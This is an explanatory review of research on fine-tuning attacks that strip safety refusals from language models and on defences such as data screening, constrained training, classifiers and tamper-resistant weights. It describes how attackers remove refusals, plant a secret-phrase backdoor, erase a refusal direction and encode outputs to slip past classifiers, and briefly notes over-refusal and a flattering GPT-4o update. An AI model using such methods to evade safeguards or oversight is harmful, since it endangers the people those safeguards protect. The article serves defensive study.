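A customer of a fine-tuning service may be able to train away a model's refusals and then ask for harmful help in plain words. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful exchanges for less than $0.20. They tested the model before and after on 330 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The share of answers that got the highest harmfulness score from a GPT-4 grader rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

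Refusals in open-weight models were no more robust to fine-tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned Meta's model for less than $200 on a single graphics chip. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused five. Its scores on two general benchmarks rose by about a percentage point, so the fine-tuning had not reduced its abilities.

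Fine-tuning on 100 or fewer examples undid most of the safety training that developers had given these models with thousands or even millions of examples. Researchers have since found two reasons why so little fine-tuning is enough.

### The first few words of a refusal

Each token a language model writes depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. If safety training then cuts the first to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the harmful answer falls to 0.0008, and the model looks very safe. But if anything puts that first token in place, the rest still follows 80% of the time.

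Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real safety training comes close to this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the team compared two models with their versions from before safety training, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones.

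Even a model with no safety training can look safe if its answers start with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. Forcing each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%, because a refusal is rarely followed by the requested help. Conversely, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained version continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

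Refusal training probably changes little beyond the opening of an answer because of the examples developers use. People who write example refusals don't start to explain a crime and then stop halfway. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own answers, those answers soon all open with a refusal, so the training rarely affects how the model would continue after a different opening.

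This also explains why the attack works so quickly. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The largest changes were in the first few tokens of the response, where safety training had also changed the model most.

Safety training can be made to affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. The team trained the same model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, which is good evidence that shallow training had caused that weakness. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the improved model, though often less thoroughly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still describes standard safety training as concentrated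 in the first few tokens, and reports that presenting the examples in a planned order made the effect 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100.

### One direction in the model's activity

The other finding concerns a model's activations, which form a list of thousands of numbers at each token. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall together.

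*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered most of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests; for example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

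A customer of a fine-tuning service can't edit activations, because the provider hosts the model. But if refusal depends so heavily on one direction, training has to change very little to disable it. This is a plausible link between the two findings, although neither team showed that fine-tuning on harmful examples works by suppressing that direction.

Refusal probably depends on more than a single direction. Erasing the direction in Llama-2 70B produced harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without the model's default instructions, which stress safety, but to only 4.4% with them, so something else was still supporting the refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, though pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work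 by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

Recognising harm and refusing to help also seem to be separate. *Minionese* describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal deep into harmful answers, which became clearer as the answers went on. These experiments don't establish that the signal survives fine-tuning, but if it does, a provider could use it to catch a customised model that no longer refuses.

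### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on popular public datasets of ordinary questions and helpful answers, and the models became less safe every time. In 2024 Qi and colleagues repeated the test with narrower tasks and got mixed results.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
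|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Alpaca) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Dolly) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Summaries of conversations | 1.8% | 2.0% |

*Effect of harmless fine-tuning on 330 harmful requests. The first three rows are from the 2023 study and the rest from the 2024 study.*

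The 2023 study offers two explanations. A model can lose an old behaviour when it learns a new one, and training for helpfulness conflicts with training to refuse. The importance of the first few tokens probably strengthens both effects. Every example in a set of helpful answers starts by helping, so training on them makes such openings more likely, even after a harmful request.

Fine-tuning on the same summaries badly weakened Llama but barely affected Gemma, so a provider can't judge the risk from the data alone. Cleaning the data doesn't always solve the problem either. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found harmful items in the training data of a model that handles images and text, and retraining without them restored only part of the model's safety.

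### Attacks on three companies' services

By 2025 some providers were screening the data that customers uploaded, so the early results no longer described their services. In July that year, FAR.AI published *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a test of the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. The researchers attacked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and ran smaller tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

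The team measured both compliance and answer quality. It gave each tuned model 60 harmful requests in six categories. An automated grader, GPT-4o mini, recorded whether the tuned model refused and rated how specific and convincing each answer was on five-point scales. The team combined these results into a score from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible).

The most effective attack consistently scored close to 1. It worked on OpenAI's models and on Claude 3 Haiku, which customers tuned through Amazon's cloud, even though OpenAI and Amazon both screened training data. Google's Vertex AI service did not screen it. Tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours.

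The attack also left the models' general ability mostly intact. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Fine-tuning can therefore avoid much of the loss of ability that complicated jailbreak prompts can cause. In several cases, newer models were easier to attack than older ones.

The grader judged whether answers were specific and convincing. Wrong answers can be both, so the scores don't prove that the models gave correct help with weapons. They do show that refusals had almost disappeared and that nothing else on these services reliably blocked the answers. Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with anything. This fits the services they tested, where other safeguards were weak or missing, but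 it goes too far as a claim about all models that run on a provider's servers, because the provider can add safeguards besides refusals.

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that training on a single prompt could be enough to shift a model's safety behaviour, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*. They said they weren't calling today's systems ineffective, but urged developers to test safety whenever they fine-tune a model. Their result means that requiring a minimum number of training examples doesn't work as a safeguard. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at ten, which was enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

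### Screening the training data

A provider can screen fine-tuning data and refuse to train on harmful examples, but how well this works depends on the screening tool. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 harmful answers from their own training data, and none flagged more than 27. OpenAI's screening at the time let the whole set through. A GPT-4 grader flagged all 100, which shows that much better screening was already possible.

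Even a perfect detector of harmful text would not flag training data that contains no harmful text. The same team wrote ten harmless examples designed to make the model more obedient. None of the tools flagged them, including the GPT-4 grader, but training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. An attacker might also choose an ordinary public dataset because it is known to weaken refusals, and a provider that tried to block all such data would have little left to train on.

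Screening can also cause problems for honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the company rejected training files they considered harmless, without telling them what was wrong. One says OpenAI blocked a dataset it had accepted a month earlier. Nobody has verified these complaints, but a stricter screen would produce false alarms of this kind.

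### Changing how the provider trains

The provider runs the training, so it can add to the customer's data or limit what the data changes in the model. In the 2023 study, mixing 100 examples of refusals with 100 harmful examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%.

In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues used the finding about first words more directly. They changed the training so that the model's predictions for the first five tokens could move only a little from the original, while later tokens could change more freely. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The restriction reduced performance only slightly on most of the tasks customers might train for. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where the tuned Llama model got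 37.4% of answers right, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The team tested this against three attacks from its earlier study, none designed with the new defence in mind. An attacker who knew the provider was protecting the openings could target what comes after them. The method also works only while the provider controls the training, so it offers no protection once someone else has the weights. Building safeguards that survive an attacker's own training is much harder.

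### Testing the tuned model

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has combined screening with a check after training. Azure simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. This can catch damage from data that looked harmless, whether or not the customer intended the damage.

Safety testing can miss a fine-tuned model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a particular three-word phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% with it. A tester can't realistically guess the phrase, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word combinations.

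Setting a pass mark is also difficult. The model with the secret phrase scored 4.2% on the ordinary test, while the model trained on harmless Alpaca data scored 31.8%. A provider that rejected every model scoring above 10% would have approved the attacker's model and rejected the one trained on harmless data.

### Keeping classifiers on the output

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change the safeguard classifiers around it, so they are probably the strongest defence a tuning service has. When Anthropic replayed its red-teamers' prompts, classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did, although the red-teamers were already trying to get around refusals when they wrote those prompts.

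Classifiers only cover the subjects their developers chose, typically weapons and hacking. A model that has lost its refusals may also help with fraud or harassment, which the classifiers may not cover. Fine-tuning could also teach a model to write harmful answers in a secret code. Even an exchange classifier might miss these answers, because the prompt doesn't have to mention a code the model learned in training. Probes may need retraining for each customised model.

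### Who can still fine-tune a leading model?

A provider can also limit who may fine-tune and which models they may fine-tune. An attacker who removes the refusals from a weaker model gets a less capable tool. In July 2025, the only Claude model in FAR.AI's test was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model, although Anthropic was already selling Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform and has published a timetable for the shutdown. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread from May 2026, a customer reports that only versions of GPT-4.1 were open to ordinary fine-tuning, while o4-mini was available for a method that trains on graded answers. OpenAI had released all of these models by April 2025.

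| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create new ones |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose the ability to create new ones |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with all tuned copies |

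*The end of self-service fine-tuning at OpenAI.*

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned model for eight days. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timetable, so the timetable isn't evidence that the company considers fine-tuning too dangerous.

While the platform remains open, access depends on whether a customer was already active. An attacker who qualifies can therefore keep using it until January, but a hospital that wants to start using it can't.

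Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models misses part of the problem because fine-tuning threatens closed models too. In April 2026, he wrote that most commercial providers offered fine-tuning, but OpenAI withdrew it a month later, which weakens his argument. Gomes also points to a gap in EU rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing refusals takes so little computing that it falls far below that threshold.

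Closed services keep one clear advantage, since a provider can detect an attack made through its own fine-tuning service and revoke the attacker's access, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Detection isn't guaranteed, as FAR.AI's attacks on two screened services showed. But the tuned model exists only on the provider's machines, so a provider that discovers the abuse later can still switch the model off.

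## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that tampering fails?

Only safeguards built into a model's weights can stop someone who has those weights, and a handful of training steps can remove ordinary refusals. Researchers have therefore tried to make models tamper-resistant, meaning that an attacker can't easily train the safeguards away.

### What would count as success

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes the problem as two moves. The developer releases a safeguarded model, and the attacker then changes its weights using limited compute, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the weights once based on a batch of examples. The developer succeeds if the model's ordinary abilities are intact at release and its harmful abilities are still low after the attack.

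Without the condition on ordinary abilities, a developer could succeed by overwriting the weights with random numbers. The limit on the attacker's budget matters too, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch. Any claim of tamper resistance therefore applies only up to a certain amount of effort. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

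Most tests in this field measure harmful ability with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but avoid the hazardous details. Guessing scores 25%, so a perfect safeguard would keep a model at about 25% no matter how an attacker trained it. Without a safeguard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta used in most of these studies, scores about 70% on the biology questions.

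### TAR: attacking the model during training

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it so that the attacks stop working.

1. Add an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. To suppress hazardous knowledge, the team trained the model so that dangerous text produced scrambled activations.
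2. Run a simulated attack on a copy of the model. The team used 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. Measure how much harmful ability the attacked copy has.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the attack would achieve less, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks. The team did this 750 times for hazardous knowledge.

The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the adjustment of the original weights is the outer loop. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

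a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when the attack has worked. R is the retain loss, which rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The constants a and b set the balance between T and R, and for biology the team used 4 and 1. Unlike ordinary safety training, TAR calculates T on the attacked copy, so the developer optimises how the model behaves after tampering. R is calculated on the model that the developer will release.

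The difficult part is calculating how a small change to the original weights would affect the model 64 steps later. An exact calculation may not be feasible, so the team approximated it by treating the attack's effect as a fixed change added to the weights. They then applied to the original weights the adjustment that would have made the attacked copy safer.

The choice of T mattered a great deal. When the team maximised the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. They got better results by maximising the model's uncertainty about the next word of a hazardous text, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

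The team then tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in its training. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on RMU, an established method for suppressing hazardous knowledge.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
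| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

*Accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions, as Tamirisa and colleagues reported it. The figures after attack are averages over all the attacks.*

TAR also reduced accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The biology version's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Since guessing scores 25%, it lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. That is a large loss for a developer to accept when its competitors release models without this safeguard.

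TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary version.

### SEAM and unlearning

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), allows harmful fine-tuning but tries to make it ruin the model. The gradient for a set of examples is the direction of weight change that increases the model's error on them fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The gradients for harmful and harmless examples normally have much in common, because both kinds of text need grammar, facts and reasoning. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions.

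SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity between g, the gradient of its error on harmful text, and h, the gradient of its error on harmless text. Cosine similarity ranges from 1, when the gradients point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against g, the error on harmless text changes by about −η(g · h). When the gradients point in opposite directions, g · h is negative, so the error rises. An attacker who keeps going should end up with a model that can't write a sensible sentence. SEAM also trains the model to do badly on harmful text and to refuse harmful requests.

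An attacker whose tampering ruins a copy of a "self-destructive" model loses only the time and computing spent on that copy. They still have the original download and can try again with different settings.

Unlearning is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. Developers typically train the model to do badly on a "forget set" of hazardous text while keeping its performance on a "retain set" of other text. If the knowledge were gone, an attacker would gain little by removing the refusals, because they would still need to find the right material and teach the model the subject. TAR's first step is a form of unlearning, and its simulated attacks are supposed to make the unlearning last.

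### Do the safeguards last?

Qi and colleagues retested TAR using the public model, the original code and attacks from the original study. TAR's designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that a third restored biology accuracy to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. Each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60% in at least one run, close to the score of the unprotected model.

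The designers' figures were within the range of the new results, so they had reported a real outcome, but not the worst one. The worst outcome matters because an attacker can make several attempts and keep the most successful.

RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn the model's activations on harmful text into noise, had the same problem. Its designers had kept the training examples in a fixed order, so every run of their test produced the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, some attacks made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Replacing the designers' training code with a widely used public program made attacks on both defences more reliable.

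Even the format of the questions changed the result. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, which looked like successful unlearning. It scored above 45% when the team put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the whole reply. A second version of TAR fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the two methods had removed the hazardous knowledge. When they fine-tuned the TAR model only on the retain set, the harmless text its designers wanted it to remember, much of that knowledge came back. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. Training on unrelated text can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain, so both methods must have left much of the information in the weights and made it harder to reach.

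Averages can hide this kind of failure. TAR's 35.2% in biology is an average over 26 attacks. The average would be about 35% if 20 attacks left the model at 25% and the other six raised it to 68%, and an attacker needs only one of those six. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, while a later version claims resistance to hundreds.

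*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including TAR, for making models unlearn hazardous biology. The researchers saved a series of versions from each method, 65 models in total, and attacked every model in 11 ways, five using prompts and six using tampering.

The team scored each method by subtracting the drop in general ability from the drop in hazardous-biology accuracy, then dividing by the drop that would have reduced the model to guessing. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no net benefit. TAR reduced hazardous-biology accuracy by 0.42 but also reduced general ability by about 0.38, so it scored 0.04 / 0.45, or 0.09.

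| Method | Unlearning score | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

*Hazardous-biology accuracy of the best version from four of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested.*

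The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. They raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on every leading method that had preserved the model's usefulness. A single step raised it by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods.

TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the TAR model had trouble writing fluently, scoring 0.12 on a test of long answers, against 0.78 for the original model, which is why its unlearning score is so low. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the side effects of their biology safeguard with multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to write.

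Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers 16% to 96% of the time from models protected by TAR or SEAM, without fine-tuning them. TAR held up better than SEAM. The team had trained both defences itself, on examples of refusals, so the result is stronger evidence about protected refusals than about unlearned knowledge. It still shows that a model can pass every fine-tuning test and fail against a simpler attack, so resisting fine-tuning, the goal of most of this research, is not enough. When Kuo and colleagues added their own attack to the defences' training, its success fell by 10% to 20%.

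### How many steps is enough?

The results for TAR look contradictory. Tamirisa and colleagues report that it withstands hundreds of training steps, Che and colleagues found that it mostly withstood 16, and Qi and colleagues broke it. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, partly explains the difference. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a TAR model at five learning rates. Its hazardous-biology accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but passed 60% after about 66 steps at the highest.

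The same model can therefore withstand 500 steps or fail to, depending on a setting that the attacker chooses. At the highest rate, the other unlearning methods in the comparison lasted between 20 and 63 steps. The undefended model took ten steps, although it started from a much higher score. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasted longer, about 126 steps.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in their literature review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that designers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers tested such defences, the best result the reviewers knew of was resistance to several hundred training steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

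Several hundred training steps are not much of an obstacle to an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it isn't yet clear whether tamper resistance can be made strong enough to hinder misuse in practice. They also consider it an open question whether finding suitable training data would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing.

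Part of the problem is that each team has tested its defence in its own way. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks, defences and tests in a single toolkit, so that researchers can run the same attacks on different defences. It measures how useful a tampered model is as well as how harmful, because an attacker gains little from a model that complies with every request but is no longer capable enough to help. A common toolkit should prevent mistakes like the fixed random seed, though it can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

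Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or starting tamper-resistance training much earlier in a model's development. Another proposal is to teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. So far, the false beliefs haven't carried over reliably to related questions.

### Why tampering is also a useful test for served models

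Ordinary users of a served model can't change its weights, but Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests still help with a problem every provider has. A red team that searches for jailbreaks can only report the worst behaviour it found. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so somebody else may find a worse one later.

Engineers deal with similar uncertainty by testing a structure under more weight than it should ever carry. Fine-tuning can serve as that kind of test for a language model, because it usually brings out a hidden ability more effectively than any prompt. If fine-tuning can't bring the ability out, a prompt probably can't either.

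The team's results mostly support this. For each of the 65 models, they compared the more successful of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 models. As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own prompt attack and kept the details from the researchers who had built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. A provider could therefore have used the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, though the estimate would have been too low for the other five models.

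Testing a model by fine-tuning it on harmful material tends to overestimate the danger from prompts, often by a lot. The score for representation rerouting rose only from 26% to 28% under the best prompt attack but to 66% under tampering. A test that nearly every model fails is also little help in identifying the safest one. Weaker tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, was more useful for ranking models because its success correlated with that of the prompt attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in results across all 11 attacks, which suggests that prompts and tampering exploit related weaknesses.

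A later attack on representation rerouting suggests that the pessimistic result was useful. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive prompts to break Circuit Breakers, which relies on this technique. They tested refusals rather than unlearned biology, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who had looked only at the 28% figure would have had more reason to be surprised.

This evidence is limited. All 65 models were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and many were successive versions from one training run, so they aren't 65 independent tests. When the team repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models trained to refuse, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but the sample was too small to establish a clear correlation with the main prompt attacks. The method also tests only the model, not the classifiers around it.

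### Slowing the attacker down

Rosati and colleagues asked whether any method of this kind could come with a mathematical guarantee. They treated tamper resistance as the number of steps an attacker needs to train a model for a harmful purpose.

The answer depends partly on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Training works by following the gradient for a short distance and then measuring it again. Where the curvature is high, even a short move can overshoot and make the model worse, so the attacker has to take smaller steps and more of them. For the fastest standard method that uses only gradients, under simplifying assumptions, the number of steps that guarantees a given result is roughly

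√(2Ld² / ε)

where L measures the curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A hundredfold increase in L means about ten times as many steps. The developer can't do much about d, because a model trained on a large part of the internet is already close to one that will help with harmful tasks. That leaves L.

The team's method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. In a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1, changing the first weight to 1,000 and the second to 0.001 leaves every output the same. But if training then adds 0.01 to the second weight, the output becomes 11 times as large, whereas in the original model it would have risen by only 1%. SpecDef does something similar to a few layers of a real model, greatly enlarging the effect of some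 weights and adding an extra layer that cancels the change.

Applying it to a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds. Scores on ordinary tests changed by at most about one percentage point. When the multiplier was large enough, fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate the team tried, and training methods that take curvature into account didn't prevent this.

With SpecDef, a developer can provably slow down anyone who applies standard training methods to the model as released, by as much as the developer likes. This would help prevent accidents, such as a company stripping out a model's refusals while training it on customer service records. But SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a major reason for choosing an open-weight model, so the company couldn't train the model at all. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can block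 training only on particular kinds of data.

The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about how these models are built, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weights in this general way. They also prove that an attacker can reverse the effect by making the model larger. If the developer has raised the critical values to M, an attacker who makes the model about m times as large can bring them down to the m-th root of M. If M is one million, the attacker can bring the values down to 100 by making the model three times as large, or to 10 by making it six times as large.

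Squaring the multiplier, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs, which favours the attacker. In an experiment on a small model with 360 million parameters, the team set the multiplier to ten million and then undid the defence. The attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which an ordinary gaming computer could manage. The same increase would be a bigger burden for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, where the attacker may already be short of memory.

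The proof covers defences that work by slowing training. It doesn't rule out a method that really removes knowledge, or one that uses special hardware or encryption to control how people run the model. Rosati and colleagues recommend exploring these approaches. They expect slower training to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

Even unskilled attackers may not be deterred for long, because once one person defeats SpecDef and shares the modified model, others can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

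## What can be done before a model's weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o, a served model, excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept the fault until its owner replaced it.

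Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence forbade it, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they're published. A developer who is unsure therefore has a reason to wait. But waiting delays the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers study a model's inner workings and let a hospital run the model without sending patient data to another company.

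Later patches and bans don't affect downloaded copies, so the developer has to act before release by deciding what the model learns, how to test it and whether to publish it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Methods for making a trained model unlearn dangerous facts have mostly left those facts in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover them. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents about weapons-relevant biology from the training text and then training models from scratch on the rest.

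Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and software then searched all the training data for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. The others could go on to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which assessed whether a document really covered those topics. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

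The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they discarded every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total, without using the classifier. For a third, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which has a larger share of scientific text, and removed 5.0% of that phase's documents instead of the 9.4% that the keyword search alone would remove. The classifier cleared nearly half of what the keyword search flagged, so a keyword filter alone discards a lot of harmless biology. Even so, the team saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

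The researchers tested what the filtered models knew with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so a model that knows nothing could do far better than random guessing. They therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

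### How long does the ignorance last?

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted nearly all of this fine-tuning. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps, so the team claims a more than tenfold improvement.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. That is good evidence that filtering kept the knowledge out rather than just suppressing it.

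The size of the advantage depends on the attack. At the highest learning rate that Rosati and colleagues tried, filtering lasted only two to six times as long as the unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to recover more than theirs did.

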